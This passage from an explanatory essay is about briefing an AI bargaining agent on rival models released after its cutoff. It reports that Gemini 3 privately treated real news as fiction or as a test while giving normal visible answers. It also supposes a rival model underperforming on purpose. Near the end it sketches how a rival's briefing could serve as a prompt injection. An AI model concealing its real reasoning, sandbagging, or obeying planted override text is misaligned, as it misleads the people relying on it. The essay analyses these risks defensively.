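Without search, GPT-5's guesses were off by 14.7 points on average and Qwen3-32B's by 19.6. With search, GPT-5's error fell to 14.0 but Qwen's rose to 20.8. Always guessing the average score would have given an error of about 21.4, so searching eliminated most of Qwen's small advantage over that baseline. GPT-5 made about three searches per question and Qwen fewer than one, and most of the documents they found were only moderately relevant.

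These effects probably understate how much search could help the purchasing agent. The search tool covered only research papers and excluded each question's source paper. Park and colleagues had first tried GPT-5's ordinary web search, but it made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so GPT-5 could have looked up answers instead of predicting them. The purchasing agent is free to look things up. GPT-5 had also presumably read a great deal about GPT-4 and GPT-4o in training, so it had less to gain from search than Sonnet 4.5, which has read nothing about Carbon.

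In a further test, GPT-5 predicted 79 results from newly released papers before outside search engines had indexed them. Its error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few results. The average error was lower, at 9.3 points, for the 23 predictions in which GPT-5 with search was more than 50% confident, so an agent could use a similar confidence rating to decide when to rely on its own estimate.

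Wu and colleagues asked models about scientific advances that had come out after each model's cutoff, and gave them unrestricted web search so they could find the answer itself. In one task, models had to date the advance, with a score of 1 for the exact month. In another, they had to say whether a claim would come true by a certain date. The researchers paired true claims with versions in which they had changed a detail, and averaged the accuracy on both, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

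| Model | Dating, no search | Dating, with search | Claims, no search | Claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 53% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 57% | 67% |

Search improved GPT-5.4's date estimates far more than those of Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the purchasing agent. If all guesses had been equally far off, search would have cut GPT-5.4's error from about 14 months to 3, but Sonnet 4.5's only from 13 to 9. The comparison is rough because the models have different cutoffs and so were tested on different events.

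When the search covered only material from before a model's cutoff, the dating scores rose only slightly, to 0.31 for GPT-5.4 and 0.28 for Sonnet 4.5. The gains came mainly from reading about the event itself. This suggests that the purchasing agent needs pages about Carbon, and that more background on older Gemini models would help it little.

One of GPT-5.4's errors with search was on the question of whether any AI system would publicly reach 90% on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, by June 2025. GPT-5.4 found that the top scores had been about 85% in late 2024 and early 2025, but it answered "Yes", reasoning that progress was fast and that a score of 90% by June was "more likely than not". Wu and colleagues counted this as an error because the evidence supported only 85%.

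GPT-5.4 forecast a score of 90% and did not claim to have found one. But the deadline had already passed, so it should have looked for the June results instead of extrapolating to them. It also erred in the opposite direction from the models on OSWorld-Verified, which knew the current score but expected the next milestone later than it came. So a correct starting point doesn't determine whether a model will overrate or underrate the systems that came afterward.

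### Believing the results

Giving a model current facts is of limited use if it treats them as fabricated. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 before its release, and the model did not accept that the year was 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy showed it recent articles and images, it replied that he had generated them with AI and pointed out supposed signs of fakery, even in the thumbnails of real search results. He then realized that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

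Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Still, the model rejected articles that a user gave it and accepted what its own search returned. If that is typical, a firm's agent may be less likely to accept news about Carbon that the firm pastes into the prompt than news the agent finds by searching.

Search didn't always correct a model's estimate either. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro which language models were at the frontier. It searched and found GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both of which existed, but in its reasoning it described them as speculative models from hypothetical scenarios and called the projections fictional. When the same user asked another question, the prompt included a simple briefing, the date February 12, 2026, which the model took as further evidence that someone was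 testing it with an invented scenario.

The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the same behavior during ordinary editing. Gemini 3 classified the author's AI newsletter as fiction, partly because it mentioned GPT-5. The model then returned normal editing suggestions that gave no hint of this.

The February user also found the visible answers nearly always reasonable, though the model spent a lot of time working through its hypothetical. The disbelief may therefore do little harm when someone only wants information. It may do more harm when an agent has to risk money on that information, because the agent could report Carbon's results accurately and still plan as if Carbon were imaginary. This is plausible given Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, in which models stated the right year without shifting their verb tenses to match.

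These reports come from individual users who read summaries of the model's reasoning, so nobody knows how common the problem was. People who discussed these cases proposed two causes. Training on many artificial tests may have taught the model to expect them everywhere. Or the disbelief may be a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack in which a document contains text meant to take control of the model that reads it. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation properly.

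It is also unclear whether later Gemini models still do this. In Google's coding test, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always used the current SDK once it had the skill, which is mildly encouraging, but a model can follow a document about software without treating it as true.

Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* says that a model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts it, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. Google recommends telling the model that the supplied text is its only source of information for the session. This might get an agent to accept that Carbon exists, but it could also make the agent accept anything else in its context, including a rival's boasts.

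### Matching the facts to the right system

GPT-5.4's results on claims show that a model can find the right document and still draw the wrong conclusion. Search raised its score by only two points, apparently because the model mostly said "yes" to both true and altered claims. On the altered claims, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 21 percentage points without search and by 51 points with search.

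In one example, a real paper found that interactions between metals outweigh the effects of an oxide support in certain catalysts. The altered claim added "for particle sizes below 2 nm", a condition the paper's abstract doesn't mention. GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered "Yes" without addressing the size. Some of these answers may have been right, because a claim can be true even if one abstract doesn't support it. But the model treated a near match as confirmation and became more confident.

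This mistake is easy to make with AI systems. A search for "Gemini 4" could return results for Gemini 4 Argon, which the agent might then apply to Carbon. Even results for Carbon may come from a version with more thinking time or better tools than the supplier uses. In Google's coding test, some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's remaining failures were on requests that explicitly asked for Gemini 2.0 models, so an old name in the request may lead a model back to old information.

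The agent also has to know which facts describe it. A table with ratings for both Sonnet 4.5 and Carbon is unhelpful to an agent that doesn't know it is Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' hint barely helped models recognize their own text.

### Changing the decision

A corrected estimate can make possible a deal that an outdated one had ruled out, but only if the agent changes its offers accordingly. There is little evidence on whether agents do this. The coding test shows that a briefing can change behavior when the new fact leads directly to an action, such as importing a different package. Bargaining requires more reasoning between the fact and the action, and the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment gained little from accurate information about their partners.

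Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same packets of evidence about 100 advances in AI. The people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%, so the packets contained useful information that GPT-4o failed to use. GPT-4o is an old model. The people may also have remembered some of the advances, although the researchers told them to skip any they recognized.

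The firm can shorten the agent's reasoning by doing part of it in advance. Along with the two ratings, it can state the chance of winning they imply and the smallest share the agent should accept. The agent then only has to apply a rule, but the firm must do the arithmetic correctly and update it when the opponent changes.

### What developers tell their own models

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and these are in effect briefings. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) gives the current date, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.1, lists the other members of the Claude 4 family, and describes Opus 4.1 as the most powerful model for complex challenges. Sonnet 4.5 came out the following month, so an agent still using the old prompt would have had outdated information about its own model family.

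Prompts for older models can correct this. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* names Fable 5.2 and the 5.5 models and tells Opus 4.7 that it is "from an earlier generation". It also warns that the user can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages claiming to come from a different model may be accurate. A purchasing agent could use a similar warning about its opponent, since a supplier can switch models between offers.

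Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.8 mentions Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the public can't use. This is useful for estimating the frontier, because an estimate based only on public releases would be too low. The Opus 4.7 prompt still describes the Mythos tier as "new", even though it lists much later models, so part of the prompt may be left over from an earlier version.

These passages describe only Anthropic's models, so they could leave Claude with current information about its own family but outdated information about Gemini. Correcting just one side of a comparison can make the estimated gap less accurate. Opus 4.7 might instead rate itself lower against every other model if it is told that it belongs to an earlier generation. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

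The purchasing agent probably wouldn't receive any of this. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the updates don't apply to the API, which companies use to build their own agents. Unless the firm writes a briefing, its agent may start without even the date.

A single sentence, such as the one about the new president, can make a large difference. According to Simon Willison, a blogger who compared several of these prompts, without that sentence Claude 4.6 would have denied that Donald Trump was president, because its training data ended too early and included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

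### Telling a model its cutoff

A prompt can also draw out knowledge that a model already has, as with the Biden–Xi meeting. That example, from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. The model answered that there was no public record of a meeting, but when its prompt stated a later cutoff, it gave the correct date, November 15.

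A likely explanation is that post-training teaches a model to decline questions about events after its official cutoff, even when its training data include some information about them. A later cutoff in the prompt then makes an answer seem appropriate. But this is one example, and the researchers caution that GPT-4o may have guessed. In October, the press had already discussed a November visit, and the model could have picked November 15 as the most likely date.

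For Sonnet 4.5, a hint might bring out more of what the model learned about early to mid-2025, since its training data run six months past the end of its reliable knowledge. The hint can't bring out anything about Carbon. Stating a cutoff that is too late could even encourage the model to invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined to give one.

### What a useful briefing contains

A briefing for the purchasing agent could be as short as this:

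> Today is November 27, 2026. You are Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and your reliable knowledge ends in January 2025. The supplier says its agent runs on Gemini 4 Carbon, released on November 10, 2026. We have not confirmed this. On November 20, we had both models write bids for 20 of our past contracts, and our judge preferred Carbon's bid in 12.

The trial results are invented, but each sentence in the briefing prevents a particular error. From the date and the cutoff, the agent can tell that its knowledge is missing almost two years. Giving the agent its own name keeps it from mistaking another model's record for its own. The briefing also separates the supplier's claims about its agent from what the firm has checked.

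The trial is more informative than a general leaderboard score because it measures both models on the same task, in the roles they will have, with a similar judge. The firm also doesn't have to correct two ratings separately. If it can't run a trial, it should at least take both scores from the same leaderboard.

Twenty contracts leave a lot of uncertainty. If Carbon wins a share p of n trials, an approximate 95% range for its true rate is

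p ± 2√(p(1 − p)/n)

If Carbon won 12 of 20 trials, its estimated win rate is 0.60 ± 0.22, so Sonnet 4.5's chance of winning could be anywhere from 18% to 62%. If Carbon won 240 of 400, the range narrows to between 35% and 45%. Sonnet 4.5's best estimate of its own chance is 40% in both cases, so if the settlement is worth 45% of the prize, it should settle to maximize its expected payoff. But after only 20 trials, it should be much more willing to change its mind if Carbon's first draft is poor.

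A briefing also needs a date because, like training data, it can become outdated. Schmid and McDonald note that users have to update skills by hand, so old files may stay in their workspaces and do "more harm than good". An outdated briefing may be worse than none if it tells the agent to trust the briefing over everything else.

### When the rival writes the briefing

Carbon's supplier may offer its own briefing, such as a page of test results attached to its first message. The supplier has a reason to exaggerate, because an agent that thinks it will lose accepts a smaller share. No published experiment seems to have tested how models respond to a briefing from their opponent, so the following is theory.

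The agent should ask how likely a weak rival would be to send the same message. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the rival is strong, after the message = odds before × P(message if strong) / P(message if weak)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is strong, which is odds of 1 to 4. The supplier's claim to have an excellent agent doesn't change these odds if any supplier would say the same, whether its agent was strong or weak. But suppose the supplier shows a result from an independent tester that every strong model would achieve but only 5% of weak ones would. That result is 20 times as likely if the rival is strong, so the odds become 5 to 1 and the probability rises to 83%.

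True results can also mislead if a supplier reports only the best of them. Suppose Carbon and Sonnet 4.5 are equally strong, and the supplier runs ten honest tests of about 75 contests each. The measured rating gaps will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 40 points. If the supplier reports only the test most favorable to Carbon, it will overstate Carbon's lead by an average of about 62 points (1.54 × 40). An agent that believes the report would put its chance of winning at 41% instead of 50%, and would accept a settlement worth 45% that it should have refused. The agent should therefore ask how many tests the supplier ran, or choose the test itself.

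The techniques that help a model accept a briefing also make it vulnerable to a malicious one. Google's skill states that the model's knowledge is outdated and that the new rules override its training. If a supplier put the same two sentences at the top of a bid, they would be a prompt injection. Sonnet 4.5 couldn't reject the message just by checking the claim about outdated knowledge, because that claim would be true.

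The agent needs to weigh each claim by who wrote it and whether anyone can check it. The firm can make this easier by putting its own facts in the system prompt and labeling everything from the supplier as the supplier's claims. For the claims that matter most, the firm can have the agent search for independent results or ask Carbon to complete a sample task. The task would also provide a transcript to compare with those of other models, though Carbon could do badly on it on purpose if its owner expected to gain more from a contest than from a settlement.
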